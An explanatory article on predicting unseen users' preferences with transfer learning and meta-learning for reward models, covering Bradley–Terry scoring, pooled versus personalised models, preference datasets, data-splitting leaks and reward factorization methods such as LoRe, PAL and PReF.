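# Predicting the preferences of unseen users: transfer learning and meta-learning for AI alignment

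## Transfer learning, meta-learning and the new user

Transfer learning uses what a system learned on one task or kind of data to improve its performance on another. Meta-learning trains a model across many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms, align language models using other models that predict which response a person would prefer. They have turned to transfer learning and meta-learning because they have few or no examples of most individuals' preferences on which to base these predictions.

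Suppose a company has collected comparisons from several thousand people, each of whom picked the better of two replies to the same prompt, and has trained a model to predict their picks. A new user then signs up and answers five such comparisons. Five two-way choices have 2⁵ = 32 possible outcomes, so they can sort new users into at most 32 kinds. More generally, *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes N answers as an N-bit description of a user. Replies differ in length, tone, politics, technical level and much else, so 32 kinds are too few to determine someone's preferences from scratch. The model has to fill in the rest using the earlier people's comparisons. Engineers call this stage, when a system knows little or nothing about a user, the cold start.

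### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Alignment work relies on these pairs because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). A reward model is a function r that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. It is trained to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones.

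The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(1), about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability, and equal scores give 0.5. For each pair in the data, the training loss is −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The loss is largest when the model confidently predicts the wrong choice.

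Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. In the ideal solution given by Halpern and colleagues, the odds of one response over another are the original odds multiplied by e^(β × the gap in reward), where β sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original model. With a reward gap of 1, the odds of the better-scored response are multiplied by 2.7 when β = 1 and by 148 when β = 5. A small error in the reward model can therefore cause a large change in the responses users see.

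### One model for people who disagree

The usual practice is to combine everyone's preference pairs, without recording whose they are, and train a single reward model on them. This pooled model is then used unchanged for every user.

Ana and Ben are two users who ask what inflation is. Ana always prefers a one-line answer, and Ben always prefers an essay. If the data contain equally many comparisons from people like each of them, the pooled model minimizes its loss by giving both answers the same score. It then predicts a probability of 0.5 that each user will prefer the one-line answer, even though both users' choices are perfectly predictable.

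Suppose Ana and Ben also rank two more responses, a clear paragraph and a rambling one. Ana's order is one-liner, clear paragraph, rambling paragraph, essay. Ben's is essay, clear paragraph, rambling paragraph, one-liner. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such pooled data, given unlimited comparisons and enough flexibility, ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The clear paragraph wins two-thirds of its comparisons, the one-liner and the essay half each, and the rambling paragraph a third. The pooled model therefore ranks the clear paragraph first, although neither user does. For each user, it gets three of the six possible pairs right, gets two wrong and ties on one, whereas a model of that user alone would get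 all six right.

When one taste is more common, the pooled model serves the minority badly. If four in five comparisons come from people like Ana, the model predicts an 80% chance that the one-liner beats the essay and picks it for everyone, so it is always wrong about Ben on that pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues call a user's income in this example hidden context, which is anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model.

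Ana and Ben are constructed cases, and real people agree with each other more than they do. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which participants judged the responses of language models. They kept the 1,287 users who had at least six conversations each and measured held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs not used in fitting for which the model picks the preferred response. The pooled model reached 64.4% and their own user-adaptive method reached 65.3%. None of the five earlier personalised methods they tried did better than the pooled model. Cai and colleagues also point out that a separate model for each person overfits when each person has made only a few comparisons, because it memorises those answers and predicts the next ones badly. Any method for new users therefore has to lie between a single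 pooled model and a separate model for each person, and it may be only slightly more accurate than the pooled model.

### Pan and Yang's account of transfer

*A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) provides the general vocabulary for borrowing from other data. Most machine learning methods assume, without stating it, that the data a model is later applied to follow the same distribution as its training data. To describe how this assumption can fail, Pan and Yang define the terms "domain" and "task".

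A domain is a set of possible inputs and a probability distribution over them, written P(X). A task is a set of possible labels and the function that assigns them to inputs, which can also be written as the conditional probability P(Y|X). In sorting documents by topic, the domain is the mix of documents, and the task is the set of topics and the rule that assigns them. Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source task and source domain to try to improve the prediction function for a target task in a target domain, where the domains, the tasks or both differ. If neither differs, the problem is ordinary machine learning.

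Pan and Yang divide the field into three settings by what differs and where labels exist.

- In inductive transfer the target task differs from the source task, whether or not the domains do, and the learner needs some labelled examples from the target.
- In transductive transfer the task stays the same and the domain changes. The source has plenty of labels and the target none, though the learner must see some unlabelled target inputs.
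- In unsupervised transfer the tasks differ but are related, and there are no labels on either side. It serves problems such as clustering.

They also distinguish four things a learner can transfer: instances, features, parameters and relations. Instances are source examples that the learner reuses with new weights. Features are a way of representing inputs that suits both source and target. The source and target models can share parameters, or prior assumptions about them. A program transfers relations when, for example, it maps the link between professor and student onto the link between manager and worker.

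Transfer can also make performance on the target task worse than it would be with no transfer at all, which Pan and Yang call negative transfer. They reprint a comparison of methods for judging whether product reviews are positive. In it, a transfer method called structural correspondence learning raised accuracy on book reviews from 72.8% to 76.8% when the source was DVD reviews, but lowered it from 70.9% to 66.1% when the source was reviews of kitchen goods. Pan and Yang describe avoiding negative transfer as an open problem and suggest that researchers first find ways to measure how similar two tasks are, so they can choose which sources to use.

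### A new user and a new situation

Pan and Yang's survey covers documents, e-mail and Wi-Fi signals but not choices between AI responses, so what follows is an interpretation of their terms.

For preferences, an input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the response that the person chose. The domain is the distribution of prompts and responses, and the task is a particular person's way of choosing among them. If Ana and Ben see the same prompts and responses but choose differently, they differ only in P(Y|X). A new user with a few answers is therefore a new task in a familiar domain. The setting is inductive, and the few answers are the labelled target examples it requires.

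The reverse case is a known user in a new kind of situation. Suppose Ana has compared two hundred replies about cooking and now asks about tenancy law. Her preference function is the same but its inputs have changed, so this is the transductive setting, where the task is familiar and the domain is new. However, Ana may want two lines on boiling rice and two pages on eviction. A single function can represent both preferences because the prompt is part of its input, but her cooking comparisons don't determine its output for questions about law.

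Writers on preferences draw the same distinction in different terms. In *PersonalLLM*, a benchmark for personalised language models, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) use "cold start" for both a new user with little history and a user who asks about a new topic. Halpern and colleagues write that a reward model has to generalise to unrated responses, to prompts outside the dataset and to people whose preferences were not collected.

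In practice the two changes often occur together. *A Survey on Transfer Learning* includes an early example close to the company's problem, a 2006 competition on adapting a spam filter to a new e-mail user. Pan and Yang class it as inductive transfer, but the difficulty they mention is a difference of domain, because the new user receives a different mix of mail. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the people who rate responses have often written the prompts as well, so a new user of a preference model brings both her own questions and her own taste. If the model predicts her preferences badly, the score does not show which of the two caused the error.

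A new user who has answered no questions fits neither inductive nor transductive transfer. Inductive transfer needs a few labels from the target, and transductive transfer needs a task the system already knows. Until the user gives a first answer, a developer can only assume they have the average preferences of other users, rely on other facts about them, or ask them a question.

The four things that can be carried over translate fairly well, with one exception.

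| What is carried over | Counterpart for a new user |
|---|---|
| Instances | Preference pairs from earlier users who seem to choose as the newcomer does |
| Features | A numerical representation of prompts and responses, learned from everybody's data |
| Parameters | Starting values for the newcomer's model, or scoring functions that all users share |
| Relations | No clear counterpart |

Zollo and colleagues tested instance transfer on simulated users, each made by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions. For each of 1,000 new users, they searched 10,000 earlier users for the 20 most similar, then showed a language model three of those users' favourite responses to prompts like the new user's. With the best of three similarity measures, this beat showing the new user's own favourite responses to five unrelated prompts. The gain was small, even though all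 the simulated users were mixtures of the same ten reward models, which should make other users' data unusually useful.

Negative transfer here means that other users' data make predictions about a user worse than having no data. In the population where four in five users are like Ana, the pooled model is wrong every time about Ben's choice between the one-liner and the essay, while a coin flip would be right half the time.

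### Treating each user as a task

Meta-learning can use data from many users without assuming that a new user shares their average preferences. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) describe the goal as training a model on a variety of tasks so that it can solve new ones from a small number of examples. Each task plays the role that a single example plays in ordinary training. The procedure draws a task, trains the model on a few examples of it, tests the model on new examples of the same task, and uses the test error to improve the model. It then repeats this with another task. Their method, MAML, looks for starting parameters that need only a few small updates to fit a new task.

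To apply this to preferences, researchers let each user be a task. They divide the people in the data into seen users, whose answers train the model, and unseen users, who were not in training and give at most a few answers afterwards. The answers of each seen user fall into a support set, the few from which the model adapts to that person, and a query set, other answers from the same person on which the researchers score the adapted model. Adapting to one user is the inner loop. Improving the shared model over many such adaptations is the outer loop. Written side by side, the difference from pooling is small:

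- pooled model: choose θ to minimise the average over users of Loss(θ, all of the user's answers)
- meta-learned model: choose θ to minimise the average over users of Loss(θ adapted to the support set, query set)

Here θ stands for the model's shared parameters. After training on many people like Ana and Ben, the pooled model scores the one-liner and the essay equally and keeps doing so. A meta-learned model may begin with the same tie, but its training penalised wrong guesses made after a few answers, which pushes it to treat one choice of an essay as evidence about every other pair that differs in length. It learns from earlier users how preferences vary, and uses the newcomer's answer to infer which preference she has. Five answers might therefore be enough, provided that the newcomer differs from others in ways that the earlier users also did. If she differs in a new way, the earlier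 data do not help and may mislead the model.

Treating each user as a task does not guarantee that a model learns to adapt. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) kept a language model's parameters fixed and trained only a shared written instruction, which told the model to summarise a user's history into a persona. The model sorted news articles and predicted star ratings, so the labels were not preference pairs, but each user was still treated as a task. On 200 held-out users for each kind of prediction, the trained instruction did no better than the handwritten one it started from. The training was then repeated with each user's history replaced by a stranger's. For news articles, the score that guided training differed by only 0.033 between the real and swapped histories, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to +0.117. A training signal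 that does not depend on whose history the model sees cannot teach it to adapt to individual users.

A task can also be a group of people or a language. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) used American demographic groups and whole countries as tasks, as well as individuals. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) treated each language as a task. It applied MAML to the Bradley–Terry loss on languages with plenty of data, then adapted the result to a new language with 100 preference pairs. This improved win rates by up to 33.4% over standard training. A hundred pairs are much easier to collect for a group or a language than from a single user.

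### How the ideas reached preferences

Neither founding source was about alignment. Pan and Yang's survey covers classification, regression and clustering. Finn and colleagues tested MAML on regression, on recognising images from a few examples and on reinforcement learning, none of which involved human judgements of quality. Pan and Yang trace the motivation for transfer learning to a 1995 workshop called "Learning to Learn", and list metalearning among the names since used for the same research.

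Researchers applied transfer learning to the cold-start problem in recommender systems early on. Pan and Yang already cite work that applied patterns in book ratings to films. For reward functions, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists a 2018 paper by Mendez and colleagues as related to the later methods. That paper inferred rewards for a series of tasks and transferred knowledge between them. Meta-learning was applied to preferences in 2022, when Hejna and Sadigh's *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* used MAML to learn robots' reward functions from comparisons. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this before, but *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (2022) had appeared a month earlier, so the idea has no single first paper. Hejna and Sadigh's tasks were jobs such as opening a door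 or a window, and they did not consider whose preferences the robot was learning.

Work on language models followed in 2023, when Zhao and colleagues trained a small added network to predict a group's opinions from a few of its survey answers. In 2025, Singh, Finn and colleagues proposed to "consider each user as a task instance" and trained a language model this way on more than a million synthetic preferences. Cai and colleagues applied MAML itself to personal reward models in January 2026. Data from real individuals have lagged behind the methods. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) compares personal reward models with a pooled Bradley–Terry model on three benchmarks, all with constructed users.

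## Gathering preferences from many people and splitting them

To learn across users, a model needs data that show which user made each choice. Data gathered for a pooled model often do not show this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HH, an open dataset of 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators. Its records do not identify who made each comparison, so researchers cannot group them by person.

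### What the data must contain

Every preference pair needs a user identifier, which can be a pseudonymous number. Singh and colleagues call this a weak requirement. Each user must also supply enough pairs to fill both a support set and a query set. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that multiple pairs from the same user are easy to obtain because annotators often answer in batches.

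A model can start adapting to a person from a single answer, but measuring its accuracy for that person takes many more. If its true accuracy for her is 64%, its measured accuracy on 15 of her pairs has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Individual results are therefore unreliable at that sample size, so researchers rely on averages over many people.

Users must also disagree about responses to comparable prompts. Suppose Ana asks only about cooking and picks short replies, while Ben asks only about law and picks long ones. They may have different tastes, or they may both prefer short recipes and long legal advice. To tell which, a researcher needs both people's choices on the same or similar prompts.

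### Datasets of real people

This research repeatedly uses three datasets collected from real people. In the table, a comparison is one choice among up to four responses, so it can yield several preference pairs.

| Dataset | People | Typical data per person | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 comparisons (median) | The participants |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 comparisons (median) | Researchers and annotators |
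| Reddit TLDR | 40 after filtering | About 3,750 preference pairs | Reddit users, whose posts the models summarised |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Most held six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two responses at each turn. These were more alike than the opening answers, and their scores were closer together. Ratings convert easily into preference pairs. For example, three answers that score 80, 60 and 30 give three pairs.

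PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so there is almost no exact overlap between users' prompts. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for prompts with the same meaning. One group of prompts asked whether God exists, and the participants who wrote them included seven religious and seven irreligious people. Across such groups, people still differed in what they preferred for the same question. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice. Some of this variation is noise because, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, one person's slider ratings are not perfectly consistent.

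Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has more data per person and more overlap in the prompts people judged. Its annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can observe disagreement directly. A separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries guided the design, but its answers are not part of the dataset.

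The survey revealed that candidate responses varied less than people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, neither person's choice reveals this preference. People in every country surveyed varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between emphasizing security and emphasizing self-expression. The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly gave secular, self-expressive answers in English. When they drew four responses independently from one model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer.

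To address this, they asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. To test whether this helped models learn, they had a judge model label pairs according to a single value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned language models on its choices. Models trained on independently drawn responses expressed the value more strongly than the original model about as often as chance. Models trained on the more varied responses did so in around 70–90% of comparisons. The judge was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the responses. However, the experiment used one judge applying broad values, and individual tastes may be harder to learn.

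Reddit TLDR consists of posts, two candidate summaries of each and the annotator's choice between them. It has the most data per person but very few people. Cai and colleagues kept the 40 annotators with at least 50 labels each, who together made about 150,000 choices. If each user is a task and half the users are set aside as unseen, only 20 tasks remain for meta-learning.

These differences affect how to interpret a failure to find individual preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 Community Alignment users, who had a median of 225 preference pairs each, with PRISM users, who had about a tenth as many. A null result on PRISM could mean that people differ little or that 15 or 20 pairs are too few to show how they differ.

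### Datasets of invented users

Because real data are scarce, many researchers simulate users. Poddar and colleagues created UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 from UltraFeedback, a dataset of response pairs with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each kind of user judges by only one score, so a "helpfulness" user always picks the more helpful response. According to the appendix to *CoPL* (2025), UF-P-2 has two kinds of user and omits every pair on which they agree. UF-P-4 has all four kinds and omits only the pairs on which all four agree, so some of its users still agree on some pairs.

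This filtering largely determines the results in advance. In UF-P-2, the two kinds of user disagree on every remaining pair. If they are equally common, a pooled model cannot exceed 50% accuracy, but one answer is enough to identify a new user's kind, so adaptation could raise accuracy to as much as 100%. This tests whether a method can detect a difference known to be in the data, but it does not measure how large such differences are among real people.

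PersonalLLM offers a wider range of users. Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, all from strong language models, so that no response would be plainly worse than the others. Their simulated users, who mix the scores of ten reward models, differ only in a set of weights w. User i's score for a response is:

R_i(x, y) = w_i1 · RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10 · RM_10(x, y)

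Here x is a prompt, y is a response and RM_1 to RM_10 are the ten reward models. Users with different weights can prefer different responses. Suppose there are only two reward models, and response A scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, while response B scores 0 and 1. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives A 1.6 and B 0.2, and picks A. A user with weights 0.2 and 0.8 gives A 0.4 and B 0.8, and picks B.

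Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random, with a setting that controls how evenly they are spread. At one extreme each user copies a single reward model, and at the other all users have nearly the same taste. With their settings, one response won a majority of users' votes on only about half of the prompts. When they instead used a reward model to judge on behalf of 500 written personas, one response won a majority on close to 90% of prompts. They do not claim that their users closely resemble people. Their formula also favours methods that model each user as a mixture of shared scoring functions, because they built the users that way.

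In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models simulating individual participants predicted those participants' judgements far less well than a baseline built on people's own consistency.

### Why meta-learning needs variety and structure

Meta-learning works only if a user's support answers help to predict her query answers. Information theory offers a way to measure this. Let c be her choice on a query pair and S her support answers. The largest possible reduction in average loss from adapting to her answers is:

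H(c) − H(c | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 for a choice that is certain and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for a coin flip (a nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). H(c | S) is the uncertainty that remains after the model has seen the support answers.

If all users choose alike, a model that has learned their common taste predicts every choice with certainty, so H(c) and the gain are both 0. Training then teaches the model to ignore the support set. If users choose at random on every pair, H(c) is 0.69 nats, but the support answers don't help predict the next choice, so the gain is again 0. If half the users share Ana's taste for short replies and half share Ben's for long ones, the model has a 50% chance of being right before it sees any answers. After one answer about length, it can predict the rest with certainty, so the gain is the full 0.69 nats. Users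 must therefore differ in ways that make one choice helpful for predicting another.

Variety also helps a model generalise to people unlike those in its training data. Singh and colleagues adapt domain randomisation from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many varied simulations so that the real world is likely to fall within the range covered in training. They treat each synthetic user as one simulation.

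### Building a million synthetic preferences

Singh and colleagues generated their synthetic preferences for three tasks. In one, users wanted reviews of films and books that were positive or negative, and short or long. In another, they wanted explanations suited to their education. The third and most elaborate task, Roleplay, covered general questions from 1,500 invented people. They built it in six steps:

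1. They generated 30 short descriptions, or personas, for each combination of age, gender and location.
2. A language model wrote questions. Anyone might ask some of them, while others suited a particular trait, such as an older person's question about retirement.
3. A model listed several viewpoints on each question and wrote an answer from each. For learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching a video, using a recipe book or taking a class.
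4. A model decided which of two answers a persona would prefer. If the persona did not settle the matter, the model chose at random and added a detail to the persona so that later choices would agree.
5. A model relabelled the pairs using the finished personas. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs where the order changed the verdict.
6. The researchers measured how often users disagreed with each other and regenerated the data when disagreement was too high.

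The third step makes the answers more varied. When one small model generated several answers to the same question, their average similarity was 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. Writing the answers from different viewpoints reduced this to 0.78, and using several models reduced it to 0.71.

The fourth step makes a persona's preferences more consistent. Before it, a persona with no mention of diet might prefer vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label the same pairs repeatedly for the same persona and measured the entropy of its labels. The fourth step reduced the entropy from 0.64 nats to 0.13. For a single pair, 0.64 nats corresponds to labels split about 66 to 34, and 0.13 to about 97 to 3.

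The support answers cannot provide more information about a user's next choice than the full persona would. Before the personas were refined, the uncertainty remaining after the persona was known was 0.64 nats, at most 0.05 nats below that of a coin flip, so a model had almost nothing to learn about individuals. After refinement, the remaining uncertainty was 0.13 nats, which raised the possible reduction to 0.56 nats.

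The sixth step keeps users partly alike, so that what the model learns from one user can help it with another who agrees with them on many questions.

This method makes the personas somewhat less realistic. Since the model settled open questions at random, a persona can read like a list of past choices. One describes a 53-year-old woman who loves spontaneous adventures, values long-term financial security, is interested in living in a van and likes dark humour. Real people have no such list to keep them consistent, so a model trained on these simulated users may infer too much from a real person's first few answers.

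### Splitting the users

Cai and colleagues randomly divide the users into equal groups of seen and unseen users, then split each person's data in half. For seen users, one half trains the model, with 10% of it as the support set and 90% as the query set. For unseen users, one half is used only for adaptation, and the main result is the model's accuracy on the other half. On Reddit TLDR, they limit unseen users to 50 adaptation pairs to imitate people who give little feedback. They repeat the experiment with 20 random divisions of users because a lucky choice of users could produce a small gain by itself.

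Singh and colleagues draw a new support set each time a user comes up in training, so the model is trained to adapt to the same person from different answers. Eldagla and colleagues reserve 20% of the data as a validation set and use it to choose settings such as the learning rate. Choosing these on the test data would make the final accuracy look better than it is.

### Splitting by conversation

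For each user, the support and query sets should contain different conversations, because randomly splitting individual pairs can put the same response in both sets.

Suppose Ana ranks four replies to one prompt A, B, C, D, from best to worst, which gives six pairs. A random split puts A over B, A over D, B over C and C over D in the support set, and A over C and B over D in the query set. A model could ignore the text of the replies and score each one by its wins minus its losses in the support set, which gives A 2, B and C 0, and D −2. These scores predict both query pairs correctly, but the model has learned nothing about Ana's taste. Across all 15 ways of choosing two query pairs from the six, this method averages 75% accuracy, counting a tie as half right. In a new conversation, the model would have no scores to use and could only guess, with 50% accuracy.

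Eldagla and colleagues note that this kind of leak lets a trained model memorise which response wins, while an untrained baseline gains nothing. Methods that fit each user's answers more closely can benefit more, so a leak could make a useless personal model appear to beat a pooled one.

Eldagla and colleagues hold out whole conversation turns, which keeps the responses to one message together. Holding out whole conversations is safer because each PRISM conversation continues from the participant's highest-rated reply. A model given the second turn with its history could therefore learn which reply was rated highest in the first.

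If ten people judge the same responses and nine of them are seen users, the model can learn which response is popular and use this to predict the tenth person's choice. This is a fair test of a new user on familiar prompts. To test a new user on new prompts, researchers must also keep the test prompts out of the training data for every user, as Zollo and colleagues do with 1,000 of their prompts.

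Even a correct split does not prevent every leak. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method that models users as mixtures of shared reward functions. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so rejected responses reached the model with stray brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone, and held-out accuracy was about 98%. Once Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model they started from. The brackets appeared in both the training and test data, so no way of splitting users or conversations would have exposed the error.

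## Representing each user as a mix of shared reward functions

The simplest way to share data across users is to assume that they all judge responses by the same few qualities and differ only in how much each quality counts. Researchers can then learn these qualities, called base reward functions, from earlier users' preference pairs, and use a new user's few answers only to estimate her user weights, the numbers that describe how much each quality matters to her.

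### Fitting a handful of numbers instead of thousands

A frozen model, one whose parameters no longer change, reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs an embedding e(x, y), which is a long list of numbers. Eldagla and colleagues use a pretrained reward model whose embedding has 4,096 numbers. User u's reward is then:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

V is a table with 4,096 rows and K columns, shared by all users. Each column is one base reward function, which turns the embedding into a single score. User u's reward is the sum of these K scores, weighted by the K numbers in w_u. PersonalLLM used the same kind of weighted sum to produce its simulated users, but here the model has to learn the scoring functions.

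Once V is fixed, each of a new user's preference pairs reduces to K numbers, the differences between the two responses' base scores. Suppose K is 2, and response A scores 2 points higher than response B on the first function and 1 point lower on the second. For a user with weights 1 and 0.5, the reward gap is 1.5, so she picks A with probability σ(1.5), about 82%. Fitting her weights to a few such answers is an ordinary logistic regression with two unknowns.

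Without the shared table, a developer would have to fit 4,096 numbers for each person. Infinitely many sets of those numbers would match five answers exactly but give different predictions for the sixth pair.

Five answers are much more informative when each user has only two weights. A user's weights are then a point on a plane, and each preference pair defines a line through the origin, with weights that favour A on one side and weights that favour B on the other. Five lines cut the plane into ten sectors, so a perfectly consistent user can produce at most 10 of the 32 possible patterns of answers. A sixth pair adds a line that crosses only two of these sectors, so if the user's weights lie in any of the other eight, her first five answers determine the sixth.

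Real choices are noisy, so real users need to give more than five answers, but the method can still greatly reduce how many are needed. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tests a version called PReF on simulated users. A separate model for each person needed about 25 times as many answers as PReF to predict that person's choices equally well.

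### Learning the shared functions

The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill in a large table of users and items by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of it. According to *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025), this doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the "items" are all possible prompts and responses. *LoRe* therefore learns functions of the embedding instead of a table entry for each item. It fits the shared reward functions, V, and the weights of all seen users together on the Bradley–Terry loss, then freezes V and fits only the weights of each unseen user.

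Fitting V and the weights together is harder than fitting either alone, because the model multiplies one set of unknowns by the other. Training can end at a poor solution, and which solution it reaches depends on the random starting values. To get better starting values, Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the answers in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the few patterns that best reproduce a table, and refine those patterns on the Bradley–Terry loss. When they trained ten models with different random seeds, the results varied much more without these starting values, especially for new users.

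Shenfeld and colleagues' method needs many people to judge the same pairs. PRISM has almost no such overlap, so they added simulated judgements until they had 50 for each prompt. Most of their evidence therefore concerns simulated users.

They also ran a small study with 28 volunteers, using base functions learned entirely from simulated users. They fitted each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default one 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The result shows that functions learned from simulated users can be useful for real ones. It doesn't show how much the individual weights contributed, because the study didn't test a response tuned to the average volunteer, which might also have beaten the default.

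More base functions can express finer differences between people, but each one adds a weight to estimate from the same few answers. With 40 answers per user on the extended PRISM data, Shenfeld and colleagues found little gain beyond six functions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested between 4 and 20 functions in a related method. Accuracy peaked at 8 on PersonalLLM and Reddit TLDR and at 12 on PRISM.

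### Preferring the response closest to an ideal

When a base function simply measures a quantity, a weighted score can predict that a user always wants more of it, or always less. For example, if a function scores brevity and a user's weight on it is positive, the model predicts that she always wants the shorter reply, down to a single word, but most people have a length they like best.

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal point model, in which each person has an ideal point in some space of features and prefers whichever option lies nearer to it. *PAL* (Chen, Rege et al., 2024) applies the model to AI responses by assuming that each user's ideal point is a mix of K prototype points that all users share. The mixing weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

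Suppose the only feature is length, and the two prototypes are 20 words and 400 words. A user with weights 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 400 = 115 words, so she prefers a 100-word reply to a 20-word or 400-word one. The actual method uses a small neural network to map the embeddings into a space where distance matches people's choices.

PAL is closer to the weighted sum than it looks. If f(y) is a response's position and a is the user's ideal point, then:

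−‖f(y) − a‖² = −‖f(y)‖² + 2a·f(y) − ‖a‖²

The first term is the same for every user, and the last cancels when the model compares two responses, so only the middle term distinguishes one user's preferences from another's. If a is a weighted mix of prototypes in the same space, that term is a weighted sum of shared functions, one for each prototype. Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, which lets the model represent a user who wants short recipes but long legal advice. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their formula.

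Chen and colleagues tested PAL on simulated users divided into two to six groups with different interests. As the number of prototypes approached the true number of groups, accuracy for seen users rose towards 100%, if each user supplied enough answers. New users needed more answers when there were more prototypes. On real judgements of Reddit summaries, the number of prototypes hardly mattered. Accuracy for seen users was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how such data are collected, since the annotators worked to a strict rubric and kept their jobs only if they agreed well enough with the researchers.

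### Weights that can and cannot be negative

LoRe and PAL require nonnegative weights that sum to 1, while PReF allows weights to be any real number. This choice matters most when there are few base functions.

Suppose there is only one shared reward function, which scores brevity. Ana likes short replies and Ben likes long ones. If weights can be negative, Ana can have a weight of +1 and Ben a weight of −1. If each user's weights must sum to 1, both have a weight of 1, so the model predicts that Ben likes short replies too, just as a pooled model would.

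Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe, which doesn't allow negative weights, on 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. All the users judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, and they disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. With a single base function, LoRe's accuracy was 0.51, which is chance level, while a model that allowed negative weights reached 0.89. LoRe caught up with two functions, because the second could be the negative of the first. One signed function could hardly have done so well unless most of the simulated disagreement lay along a single dimension, so real users' tastes may require more functions.

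Non-negative weights protect against noise. If every base function scores A above B, then every mix of them does too, so no user's answers can reverse a preference that all the functions share. With signed weights, a few careless answers can turn a weight negative. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted one signed function to real data, this happened in 13 of 1,000 fits and reversed every prediction for the user concerned. The drawback of non-negative weights is that they cannot describe a new user who truly disagrees with all the base functions.

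Weights that sum to 1 also cannot show how consistent a person is. Two users may care about the same qualities in the same proportions, but one follows those preferences strictly while the other often picks almost at random. Free weights can capture this difference through their size. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) keeps the sum at 1 and divides the reward gap by a separate temperature τ for each user. For a gap of 0.5, a user with τ = 0.25 picks the better-scored response 88% of the time, compared with 56% for a user with τ = 2.

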